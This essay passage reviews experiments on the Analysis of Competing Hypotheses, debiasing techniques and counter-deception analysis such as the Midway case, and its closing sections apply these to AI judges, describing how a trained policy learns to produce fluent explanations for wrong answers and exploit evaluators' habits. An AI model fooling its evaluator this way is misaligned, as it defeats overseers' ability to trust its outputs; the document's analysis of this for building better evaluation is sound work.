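Bayes' rule gives the Conda a probability of 46%, the Dengo 31%, the Bango 15% and the Acanda 8%, if the features are independent. The ACH group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the control group's by 21. Random numbers would have been off by 33. With only 25 people in each group, ACH's true effect could plausibly range from 2 points better to 11 points worse. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit on this problem. It doesn't establish that ACH does harm,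 although Mandel and colleagues warn that it can.

ACH also did not help analysts pick the right tribe. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), a second article on the same trial, reports that 9 of 25 analysts with ACH and 8 of 24 without it chose the Conda. Guessing would have produced about six in each group. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 177% on average with ACH and 154% without it.

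The ACH group did much better at rating how useful each feature was. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. This was the largest effect in the trial, and it supports Heuer's idea that comparing one item with every hypothesis shows which items matter. But the better ratings didn't make the ACH group more accurate. Analysts who rated usefulness well also tended to give better probabilities in the control group, but the two were almost unrelated in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that people taught ACH learn to evaluate evidence along the rows but are then given a poor rule for adding up the columns.

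The numbers in the problem support this explanation. Suppose an analyst gives a tribe −2 for each feature on which only 10% of its members match the prisoner, −1 for each on which 25% match, and 0 when the share is higher. All four tribes then score −7. This may be why 20 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group ranked at least two tribes equally, compared with 3 of the 16 control analysts who ranked all four.

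Base rates would have broken the tie. The twelve features alone slightly favor the Acanda over the Conda, by about 1.1 to 1, and the Conda come first only because there are six times as many of them. Thirteen of the 25 control analysts used the base rates, but only three of the 25 with ACH did. Following the steps of ACH seems to have drawn analysts' attention away from the base rates they were given. The problem was also unusually hard for ACH because the scoring rule could hardly separate the tribes. ACH might have done better on a problem where one item nearly ruled out a hypothesis.

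Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) tested ACH on 147 Canadians, who judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using it. Karvetski and Mandel report that the ACH users were no more accurate than a control group, and that their averaged answers got worse after they used the method.

The same experiment tested whether people notice redundant evidence. Two of the clues were perfectly correlated, so anyone who knew the first learned nothing from the second. ACH users tended to rate both as if they were independent, the same mistake as with the uniforms and the media report in the tanker table. Making the redundancy more obvious made this mistake more common. Karvetski and Mandel think that people who saw that two items were alike copied the ratings from one row to the next.

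### The record of the reasoning

Even if ACH does not make conclusions more accurate, it might leave a record that colleagues can check. Dhami and colleagues examined the 50 analysts' written notes to see what each had done.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Considered all four tribes | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Considered all twelve features | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
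| Took account of how diagnostic the features were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on a few assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Applied their own scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their earlier judgements | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made the records more complete but less reliable as an account of how the analysts reached their conclusions, since nine of the 25 ended with a conclusion that their own final table did not support. The last two rows probably make the control group look better than it was, because they include only the analysts whose notes were clear enough to check. But a completed ACH table looks checkable, and a colleague who reads one will tend to assume the conclusion came from it.

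The scoring is inconsistent partly because the scale doesn't define the difference between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent". Mandel and colleagues give an example in which five items count weakly against one hypothesis and three count more strongly against another. An analyst who readily uses −2, the score for "highly inconsistent", gets totals of −5 and −6, while one who rarely uses it scores every item −1 and gets −5 and −3. The two analysts agree about all the evidence but rank the hypotheses in opposite orders.

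Many analysts also did not follow the method. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes by contradicting evidence alone, as they had been taught, and 19 also counted supporting evidence. Counting it was reasonable given the faults of the scoring rule. But this means the trial tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it, which is what agencies get in practice but may differ from ACH as Heuer designed it. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 report that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also found that the UK Ministry of Defence departs from the method in its manual by telling analysts to score how likely each item would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

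The last step of ACH, naming what would change the verdict, had mixed results. Eighteen of the 25 analysts named at least one future sign to watch for, and together they named 68. Of these, 22 could confirm the analyst's conclusion, 19 could contradict it, and 27 could do either. Heuer wanted analysts to look for signs that would prove them wrong, but these analysts showed no preference for such signs.

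The table itself may not need much teaching. Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew one without being asked, and 14 of them put the hypotheses across the top, as Heuer recommends. Heuer's layout may not be the best, though. In another experiment, 161 students and staff at a UK university judged two hypotheses from the same twelve items of evidence, presented as a standard ACH table, as a table with the hypotheses down the side, or as text. Most people who saw the standard table or the text chose the hypothesis with more evidence for it, although it also had more evidence against it, while most who saw the hypotheses down the side chose the other one. Putting the hypotheses down the side lets people read all the evidence about one hypothesis from left to right, which may make it easier to notice evidence that contradicts it. The experiment used only one problem, and nobody has yet shown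 that changing the layout makes working analysts more accurate.

Additions to ACH may also improve the record of an analyst's reasoning. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with 20 students in which one group used a version that also asked for their premises and prompted them with critical questions. This group stated its assumptions more explicitly than the students who used ordinary ACH, and its reasoning was easier to repeat. The experiment did not show that the group was less biased or more accurate.

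### The favourable review

In 2017, Stephen Coulthart reviewed the evidence for twelve structured analytic techniques and reached a much more positive conclusion, describing ACH as effective and the evidence for it as highly credible. Mandel and colleagues consider this conclusion unwarranted. They argue that the experiments available at the time were small, several lacked a suitable control group, and almost none measured accuracy. Even if Coulthart read those experiments correctly, most of them could show only that ACH reduces bias.

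The details of the early experiments support the critics. In one, nine groups of three students all used a version of ACH, with no control group. The groups still showed confirmation bias, especially those whose members agreed from the start. In another, 27 junior engineers used either ACH or one of two techniques that were not mainly designed for testing hypotheses, and the ACH users did not consistently do better. Some control group members in the early experiments already knew ACH and may have used it, which could have hidden a real benefit. These experiments are therefore weak evidence against ACH as well as for it.

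The reader on Hypothes.is suggests a broader version of the same problem. Heuer's ideas have circulated among analysts for decades, so analysts who never learned ACH may still have absorbed its main lesson. This could help explain why the experienced analysts in the *Iowa* experiment showed less bias than the novices. It is a less convincing explanation for the results with law students and members of the Canadian public.

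### Tidy problems and real ones

Defenders of ACH can object that the test problem was artificial, since real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages, a complete list of hypotheses and a truth serum. Mandel and colleagues accept that it was artificial, but reply that if ACH doesn't help people evaluate hypotheses when the evidence is simple, there is no good reason to expect it to help when the evidence is worse.

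This reply is only partly convincing, because a tidy problem leaves little room for the mistakes ACH is meant to prevent. An analyst can't easily overlook an explanation when all four are printed on the page, and 48 of the 50 analysts considered all of them. Twelve items of evidence are also few enough to keep track of without a table, whereas the US handbook recommends ACH for large amounts of data. Of these experiments, only the one with 27 engineers measured how many hypotheses people thought of on their own. ACH users did not consistently think of more, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

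Karvetski and Mandel designed an experiment to answer this objection. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants rated with NATO's reliability codes. Participants first stated what probability each of these terms meant to them, so the researchers could calculate what each participant should conclude by their own standards.

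Suppose a participant thinks that "likely" means 75%, that a poorly rated informant is right 55% of the time and that a top-rated one is right 95% of the time. The background check says the suspect is likely to be a street artist and the poorly rated informant agrees, but the top-rated informant says he is a gang member. The odds in favour of a street artist are:

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.55}{0.45} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.19$$

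This means that the participant should put the probability of a gang member at about 84%.

The probabilities people gave were far from these calculations, and ACH did not bring them closer. In both groups, the answer people thought more likely matched the one implied by their own numbers only about 65% of the time. Both groups were also much too cautious. Their numbers implied probabilities that averaged 33 points from 50%, but the probabilities they gave, after the researchers adjusted each pair to add up to 100%, averaged only 13 points from 50%.

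Some cases were mirror images, with the same evidence pointing to the opposite answer. A consistent person would give mirror-image probabilities, but people who used ACH were off by an average of 22 points and the control group by 18. The difference is small and of borderline statistical significance, but it goes against the belief that a structured procedure at least makes people more consistent.

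The ACH tables also showed that people gave weight to worthless evidence. When participants considered an informant no more reliable than a coin toss, the informant's claim still affected their ratings about a third as much as a claim they considered certain. The control group filled in no tables, so ACH may have exposed this error without causing it.

The graffiti cases had no true answers, so this experiment could test only whether people's judgements were coherent, which is an indirect sign of accuracy. But it shows that the poor results also occur on problems without exact numbers. The *Iowa* experiment, with its 60 items and conflicting experts, and Whitesmith's Iraq scenario were also closer to real analysis, and neither found a benefit for analysts. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter of Whitesmith's book, compares earlier experiments and finds no compelling evidence that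 order effects or confirmation bias work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. This makes it more reasonable to apply results from other people and problems to analysts. But nobody has tested ACH where it would have the best chance to help, with a team that works for weeks on a real question and has to find its own hypotheses.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

Agencies often defend ACH by saying that they can't just leave analysts to their intuition. Mandel and colleagues reply that agencies could instead let analysts judge as they like and then use statistics to improve their answers. The researchers tried this on the answers of all 50 analysts in the tribe experiment.

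The first step is to make each analyst's probabilities add up to 100%. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the procedure subtracts 5 points from each and gets 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This is the smallest change that makes the probabilities coherent. It reduced the average error from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the difference between the ACH group and the control group. The ACH users' larger errors had therefore come mainly from probabilities that were too high overall. The correction doesn't change which tribe an analyst ranks first, so it can't fix a wrong first choice.

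The second step is to average the corrected answers of several analysts. With all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61% less than at the start. Three analysts were enough for most of the improvement. Giving more weight to analysts with more coherent answers did not help further.

These gains are less impressive than they sound. When Mandel and colleagues applied the same steps to random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount, because averaging many random answers brings the estimate for every tribe close to 25%. Answering 25% for every tribe, without using any of the information, would have given an error of only 13 points, less than the average analyst's error after correction. Copying the tribes' shares of the population would have given an error of about 10 points, nearly as good as the average of all 50 analysts.

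The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that averaging uses real knowledge. As the researchers averaged more analysts' answers, the ranking came closer to the correct one, whereas averaging random numbers never improved it. Individual analysts knew something about the answer, but their separate mistakes hid that knowledge. These results come from a single problem with one set of correct probabilities, so the 61% may not apply to other problems.

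Real forecasts provide some support. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a classified prediction market in which US analysts made forecasts and could see the combined estimate of all participants. These forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had produced in the usual way on the same questions. Other research found that analysts' forecasts tended to be too cautious, and that making them more extreme afterwards removed much of the error.

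Training can also make individual judgements more coherent, if it teaches people how to combine evidence. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which analysts, for each of eight problems, judged the probabilities of two hypotheses and then chose one. At first, 53% consistently chose the hypothesis they had just called more probable. After a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did.

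Correction and averaging don't record why anyone reached a conclusion, so they don't replace ACH for that purpose. They also remove only errors that differ from person to person. Before the Iraq war, analysts at several agencies presumed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and averaging their estimates would have preserved this shared error.

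## Devil's advocacy, assumption checks and considering the opposite

ACH made analysts better at seeing which evidence mattered, but its scoring rule undid much of that benefit. Several simpler procedures have no table or scoring and only make people consider how a conclusion could be wrong before they settle on it.

| Procedure | What the person does | Error it should catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
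| Devil's advocacy | Argues against the group's conclusion, whatever they personally believe | A group agreeing before anyone has challenged the conclusion |
| Key assumptions check | Lists the assumptions behind a conclusion and asks what would make each one false | Treating an assumption as a fact |
| Premortem | Imagines that the judgment has turned out to be wrong and explains why | Overconfidence |
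| Considering the opposite | Looks for reasons why the opposite might be true | Confirmation bias |

Before the invasion of Iraq, for example, a key assumptions check would have listed "Iraq still has these weapons" as an assumption that might be false. A devil's advocate could have argued that the aluminium tubes were for rockets.

The number of structured analytic techniques has grown rapidly with little testing, according to Mandel and colleagues, who cite a 2018 article by Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock among other sources. They say agencies believe that an imperfect technique must be better than none. Most of the evidence on the simpler procedures therefore comes from psychologists, who usually tested students.

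### Asking people to be fair

In two experiments, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), *Considering the opposite*, found that telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment tested how people evaluate new evidence on social issues they already have opinions about, and the other tested how they check a first impression of someone's personality. The experiments had 150 participants, according to a catalogue entry for the article. Bias also fell when participants received no explicit instruction, only materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

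People who weigh evidence unfairly usually believe they are already being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Considering the opposite is a more specific task. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes one version, in which people ask themselves whether they would have thought as highly of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. A reader of the Belphin argument could similarly have asked whether a distant solar system would be just as natural a home for robots.

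The same idea has worked on other biases. *Reasons for Confidence* describes an experiment in which people answered two-option general-knowledge questions. Before stating how confident they were, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both options. The researchers expected this to reduce overconfidence, and the review reports that listing reasons an answer might be wrong did so. Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude that considering other causes of an event can reduce hindsight bias, the feeling afterward that one knew it all along.

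Considering the opposite also helps experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which people's estimates are pulled towards a number they have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. But the benefit can be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who saw a high anchor gave a supplier inflated ratings. Considering the opposite lowered only some of those ratings, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and these reductions were statistically significant only in one-sided tests, which look for a change in one direction.

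### Any plausible alternative

Many questions have no single opposite. If pirates did not hijack the *Aegean II*, several other things could have happened to it. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether people have to consider the exact opposite or whether another alternative works as well.

Explaining how something could be true makes it seem more likely, and this bias matters for anyone who judges explanations. In a 1977 experiment, people read a psychiatric patient's history and explained why the patient might later commit suicide or give money to the Peace Corps. They then thought the event they had explained was more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

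In Hirt and Markman's first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Both had made two risky choices and two cautious ones on a test, so the information showed no link between taking risks and success. The students then explained why there might be a positive link, a negative link or no link, and some also explained a second possibility. They then rated the real relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

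| What the students explained | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| Only a negative link | 5.9 |
| Only no link | 8.1 |
| Only a positive link | 10.1 |
| Any two of these | 8.2 to 8.9 |

A second explanation removed the effect of the first, even when it was not the opposite. For students who had first explained a negative link, explaining the absence of a link worked as well as explaining a positive one.

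The ratings also help to explain why it worked. The groups that gave two explanations all averaged between 8.2 and 8.6. If they had split the difference between their explanations, the students who explained "negative" and "none" would have averaged about 7.0, and those who explained "positive" and "none" about 9.1. Confusion doesn't account for the result either, because these students were as confident as everyone else and did not retreat to the middle of the scale. When they gave reasons for their ratings, they mentioned the possibilities they had explained and those they had not about equally often. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation makes people realise the question is more open than they thought, so they begin to consider further alternatives by themselves.

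In a second study, 548 students predicted a football game between two fictional schools, Norwood and Medway. Explaining a convincing Norwood win shifted students' predictions towards Norwood. Students who also explained a narrow Norwood win did not show this shift, even though both explanations favoured the same team. Their memories still favoured Norwood, compared with those of students who had explained nothing, but their predictions no longer followed their memories.

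The third study found a limit. In early summer 1993, 115 baseball fans estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their division. Most of them first explained how the Expos could win, and some then explained how another team could.

| What the fans explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
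| Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were in their first season, and almost nobody thought they could win. Explaining a Marlins victory therefore did little to make the fans doubt the Expos. Each group had only about 19 people, but the difference between the Marlins and the other alternatives was large.

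In these studies, "debiased" means that people's judgments returned to those of people who had explained nothing, which need not be accurate. The firefighter data showed no link, yet students who explained nothing still believed in a positive one, and so did those who explained two possibilities. The students who explained only a negative link ended up slightly closer to 7. Believing in a positive link wasn't quite an error, since the question was about firefighters in general, but considering an alternative did not remove the students' prior belief.

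These studies also did not test whether people lose more confidence in wrong conclusions than in right ones. Explaining a Cardinals victory reduced confidence in the Expos by 23 percentage points, and nothing in the procedure would have made the drop smaller if the Expos had been certain to win. In the terms used for evaluators, the procedure may change only the decision criterion. The same doubt applies to the premortem, which makes people explain a failure. If explaining an event makes it seem more likely, a premortem should increase people's doubts about good judgments as well as bad ones.

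### When reasons are hard to find

Asking people for ten reasons against a conclusion instead of one can backfire, because they judge the case partly by how easily the reasons come to mind. Someone who struggles to find a tenth reason may decide that the case against the conclusion is weak.

Two experiments on belief perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief after its basis has turned out to be false, found this effect in both directions. Participants learned of an outcome, listed reasons for it or for a different outcome, and later found out that the report was not genuine. Those who had listed many reasons for the reported outcome then believed in it less than those who had listed only a few. Those who had listed many reasons for a different outcome believed more strongly in the reported one, even compared with people who had listed no reasons, so asking for many counter-reasons made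 the bias worse.

This probably also explains the Marlins result, since a victory by a hopeless team is hard to explain. That difficulty was informative because the Marlins really were unlikely to win. But difficulty that comes only from the number of reasons requested is not evidence about the conclusion, so it is safer to ask for a few reasons than to set a high quota.

### Averaging a first answer with a second

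Considering the opposite can also get a second opinion from the same person. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half then looked at their first estimates again and followed four steps: assume the estimate is wrong, think of a few reasons why, decide whether these suggest it was too early or too late, and make a new estimate. The other students just estimated again without seeing their first answers. The researchers averaged each student's two estimates.

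Averaging helps most when the two estimates are on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose an event happened in 1750 and the first guess is 1790, which is 40 years too late. If the second guess is 1730, the average is 1760, only 10 years off. Even a much worse second guess can help, since any guess between 1630 and 1790 brings the average closer to 1750 than the first guess was. But a second guess of 1810 makes the average worse, because it is also too late, and by even more.

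By Herzog and Hertwig's measure, averaging a student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% for students who followed the four steps (an effect size of 0.53 standard deviations) and by 0.3% for those who simply guessed again (0.12). Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced it by 7.1% (0.86). The new estimates were not reliably better than the first ones, so the benefit came from combining the two.

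White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and traced the tenfold difference to Herzog and Hertwig's use of each student's median improvement across questions. Students who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those who followed the four steps. A repeated answer counts as zero improvement, so a student who improves on 17 questions, gets worse on 15 and repeats 8 answers has a median of exactly zero, however large the improvements are. The median was zero for 29 of the 51 students who just guessed again.

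White and Antonakis instead compared each student's typical error before and after averaging. That error started at about 131 years and fell by 5.1 years in both groups. The effect size was 0.38 with the four steps and 0.39 without them. Another control group also improved by 5.1 years.

In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) concede that the advantage of the four steps depends on the measure. They argue that people's reluctance to change their answers is a real psychological fact, so there is no reason to exclude it from the measure. They have some support, because the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth 13.6% of the time with the four steps and 7.9% without. If repeated answers are left out, the figures are still roughly 14% and 10%. But anyone who just wants smaller errors has little reason to prefer the four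 steps to a second guess. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, still cites the tenfold improvement to support asking language models a similar question.

Other ways of making the second answer more independent of the first may work better. Herzog and Hertwig cite evidence that averaging helps more when time passes between the two guesses. The review of debiasing research describes experiments in which people imagined what someone who disagreed with them would guess, and averaged that with their own guess. This helped more than imagining someone who agreed.

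### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate provides outside opposition, but everyone knows it is assigned. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether that matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments that seemed to come from three other group members, but the researchers had written them in advance. Two members agreed with the participant on a low amount. The third either agreed too, argued for a high amount out of conviction, or made identical arguments for a high amount because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

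*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view. In a second experiment, Nemeth and colleagues varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion, which could match the assigned position, contradict it or remain unknown. They also counted and rated the solutions people came up with. A sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one known to believe the assigned position.

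Since the arguments were worded the same in the first experiment, the difference must have come from how people responded to the person making them. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a person who really disagrees stimulates others to think, whereas you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a dissenter can free people from the influence of a unanimous majority even when the dissenter is wrong. But the experiments measured how much and how well people thought, not whether they reached the right conclusion, and a compensation award has no correct answer to check against.

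Devil's advocacy may still be useful for exposing assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. They compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a counterplan based on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan. The study compared only these two forms of organised dissent, so it doesn't show how either compares with ordinary discussion.

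The case for the key assumptions check is similarly indirect. In a small experiment described by Dhami and colleagues, asking students for their premises led them to state their assumptions more explicitly. But Heuer found that asking did little good unless analysts also had a rival conclusion to compare with their own.

### Which features to keep

These tests suggest that giving people a specific rival conclusion to consider works better than telling them to be careful. The rival has to be plausible, and a few reasons for it are enough. A second judgment helps most when it comes from someone else, and averaging it with the first is safer than replacing the first. Finding someone who actually disagrees works better than assigning someone to argue the other side.

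Evaluators can come up with the rival argument themselves or be given one. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, gave 251 people false information and then retracted it. Some participants wrote their own explanation of why an alternative claim might be true, some received ready-made counter-arguments, and others learned about belief perseverance. The ready-made arguments had a very large effect in returning opinions to where they were before the false information, while the other two methods had medium effects. Reading the arguments also took less effort than writing an explanation.

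Supplying the argument helps when people would fail to think of a good one themselves. But Siebert and Siebert knew which claim was false, so they could supply arguments against it. A well-written argument against a true claim might have changed people's opinions just as much, so the benefit depends on the arguments being chosen by someone who knows the answer and wants the judge to find it.

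## Judging evidence chosen by someone who wants to deceive

The tanker table was scored as if nobody had arranged the evidence. Suppose pirates hijacked the *Aegean II* and wanted to frame a militia. They could buy police uniforms and have a friend tell local reporters that the militia had seized the ship. The uniforms and the media report are the two items that scored −2 against piracy, and without them piracy ranks first. An analyst could rate every item carefully and still blame the militia, because the pirates made the evidence fit that story.

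Heuer saw this problem, and in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* he suggests that analysts also rate how easily someone could fake or hide each item. For the few items that decide the verdict, they should imagine themselves as the opponent's deception planner and work out what the opponent would gain and lose by deceiving them. He also tells them to keep deception on the list of hypotheses even if they see no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. But none of these steps affects the inconsistency score. The tribe experiment couldn't show whether they help, because Mandel and colleagues ruled out deception by giving their fictional prisoner a truth serum.

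An AI evaluator is often in a worse position than the tanker analyst, because the policy writes the whole explanation and so chooses most of the evidence.

### Why deception usually works

Long before he published the eight steps, Heuer (1981) argued in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that reinforcing what a target already believes is much easier than changing the target's mind. People notice what they expect and explain away the rest. In one wartime case, British intelligence secretly controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that Germany would trust the others more. The Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

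Heuer's main historical evidence comes from Barton Whaley, who examined 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases involved exploiting the target's existing beliefs. The 91% is probably too high as a general success rate, since failed deceptions are less likely to be included in a collection of famous surprises. The more useful finding is that the target had some warning in every case, though this evidence against the false story usually didn't help.

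People have several other habits that help a deceiver. They are more confident in a small, consistent set of evidence than in a larger set with some contradictions. They tend to treat information that is 80% reliable as either certain or worthless. They overlook what is missing, and they often keep an impression after learning that its source was lying. A trained policy doesn't need information about these habits to benefit from them. For example, the policy that argued about the Belphins had learned to stop contradicting itself, which made its evidence look small and consistent.

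### Adding deception to the table

In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004) worried that ACH could make analysts easier to deceive, because it doesn't prompt them to ask how often the same evidence would appear if a hypothesis were false. In the krypton example, the innocent explanation was pipeline testing, but a government might also release the gas as a cheap way to make its neighbours think it was enriching uranium.

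Their variant, ACH-CD (the letters stand for counter-deception), works as follows:

1. Analysts list hypotheses that exclude one another, including some in which the opponent hides or stages something. The software adds "other".
2. They list the evidence, including things they would expect to see but haven't.
3. For each item and each hypothesis, they estimate how probable the item is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.
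4. The software builds a Bayesian network from these estimates.
5. It then ranks possible observations by the logarithm of their likelihood ratio.

The ranking shows which observations a deceiver would have to hide, which ones a deceiver might want to fake, and which make no difference. Analysts can then search for whatever the deceiver most needs to hide, though the ranking would be just as useful to someone planning a deception.

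Analysts also have to distinguish coordinated deception from ordinary faults. A blurred photograph may come from fog or a smokescreen, and a false report may come from a greedy informant or a double agent. Analysts can't tell which from a single observation. But ordinary faults rarely form a pattern, while a deceiver running a coordinated deception has to keep telling the same story through many channels for as long as it lasts.

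*Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis* (Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, 2006) gives another reason to keep the weak evidence that step 4 of ACH requires analysts to delete. A deceiver will concentrate on the strongest indicators, faking those that support the false story and hiding those that support the true one. The remaining clues to the truth may be many small details that nobody bothered to fake. If analysts delete these, they keep mainly the evidence that the deceiver controlled. Missing evidence also matters, because a deceiver may have hidden it. *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) shows that a model performs better when it counts what analysts failed to observe as well as what they observed.

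### The Battle of Midway

Stech and Elsässer demonstrated ACH-CD on the American deception before the Battle of Midway. In spring 1942, the Japanese navy planned to invade Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, and to destroy the US aircraft carriers when they came to retake it. American codebreakers and analysts had worked out more than 90% of the plan. The US carriers waited near Midway while fake radio traffic suggested that they were still in the South-West Pacific. In the battle, which began on June 4, they sank four Japanese carriers.

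During the Japanese planners' war games in early May, someone suggested that American carriers might ambush the fleet from its flank, but the umpire's rulings prevented any serious planning for it. Stech and Elsässer argue that the planners considered the possibilities one at a time and never compared all of them with all the evidence.

They then made that comparison themselves with 18 items of evidence, first with ordinary ACH and then with ACH-CD. They also built a Bayesian network.

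| | Americans surprised, then respond | Americans surprised, stay away | Americans waiting in ambush |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items against, ordinary ACH | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Items against, ACH-CD | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Network, starting probability | 70% | 20% | 9% |
| Network, evidence up to May | 29% | 1% | 70% |
| Network, evidence up to June 3 | under 2% | under 1% | 98% |

Under Heuer's scoring rule, ordinary ACH favours the hypothesis that the Americans would stay away, while ACH-CD favours an ambush. But the ambush leads by only one item, and one of the 18 items is a scout plane's report of American carriers on the morning of the battle. Without that report, the two hypotheses tie at seven in the ACH-CD table.

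In both tables, the intercepted radio traffic also counts as evidence against an ambush, even though the Americans were faking it to hide one. ACH-CD should prevent this mistake. If their carriers were lying in ambush, the Americans might well create radio traffic somewhere else, so the traffic should hardly have counted against that hypothesis.

The network gives a much clearer answer. When Stech and Elsässer entered only the possible signs of deception, the probability of an ambush rose from 9% to over 85%. For example, Japanese aircraft had not seen the carriers in the South Pacific after May 17, although the carriers' radio traffic continued, and American patrols from Midway had extended their range from 500 to 700 miles. This change implies that the signs together are about 47 times as likely with an ambush as with a surprised fleet that responds later.

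Stech and Elsässer chose those probabilities themselves, sixty years later, knowing who had won. The 98% therefore shows that their network can express the argument for an ambush, but not that Japanese analysts would have reached it in 1942. They mention experiments on planning and detecting deceptions but don't report how well analysts did. Better analysis might not have saved the fleet. By June 2 the naval staff in Japan suspected that American carriers might be preparing an ambush, but the Japanese carriers did not receive the urgent message.

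Work on cyberattacks, where attackers can plant clues that point to another country, also relies on demonstrations. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) illustrates its method with fictitious countries. Pareschi points out in *Analytic Abduction* (2026) that an attacker who can predict how analysts reason can exploit their habit of settling on an answer early. Pareschi's system therefore keeps several explanations open until one passes a threshold, which is higher when a mistake would do more harm.

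### A fluent explanation as evidence

The Midway radio traffic became poor evidence once the Americans could produce it without the carriers being there. Training can make a fluent explanation poor evidence in the same way, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose that 60% of a policy's answers are right, and that 95% of the right answers come with a fluent explanation. Early in training, 30% of the wrong answers do too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer with a fluent explanation is right is:

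$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.30} \approx 0.83$$

Training then teaches the policy to explain its wrong answers better, until 90% of them are fluent:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.90} \approx 0.61$$

The likelihood ratio has fallen from about 3.2 to 1.06, so a fluent explanation is now almost no evidence that an answer is right. Answers with fluent explanations are right 61% of the time, compared with 60% for all answers. A judge that still uses the old ratio will be 83% confident in them.

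| Out of 100 answers | Early in training | Later in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right and fluent | 57 | 57 |
| Wrong and fluent | 12 | 36 |

If the judge accepts every fluent answer, it rejects only 10% of wrong answers, down from 70%, and still rejects 5% of right ones, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. Raising its threshold wouldn't restore the lost information. If it accepted only answers it considered at least 90% likely to be right, it would reject all 100.

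The judge needs to estimate how likely this explanation would be if the answer were wrong. It can't do that from the explanation alone, because the likelihood depends on how well the policy has learned to defend wrong answers. Developers can estimate it by giving the current policy questions with known answers and counting how many of its wrong answers come with fluent explanations. They would have to repeat this as training continues. The estimate could still be too low for the questions that matter most if the policy more often gives fluent explanations for wrong answers on hard questions without an answer key.

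The judge also needs evidence that is hard to fake. At Midway, the Americans could fake a carrier's radio traffic much more easily than a sighting of the carrier. A policy can adopt a confident tone and cite a page number with almost no effort, but it has a harder time producing a real passage that supports a wrong answer, or a faulty program that passes tests the policy has never seen.

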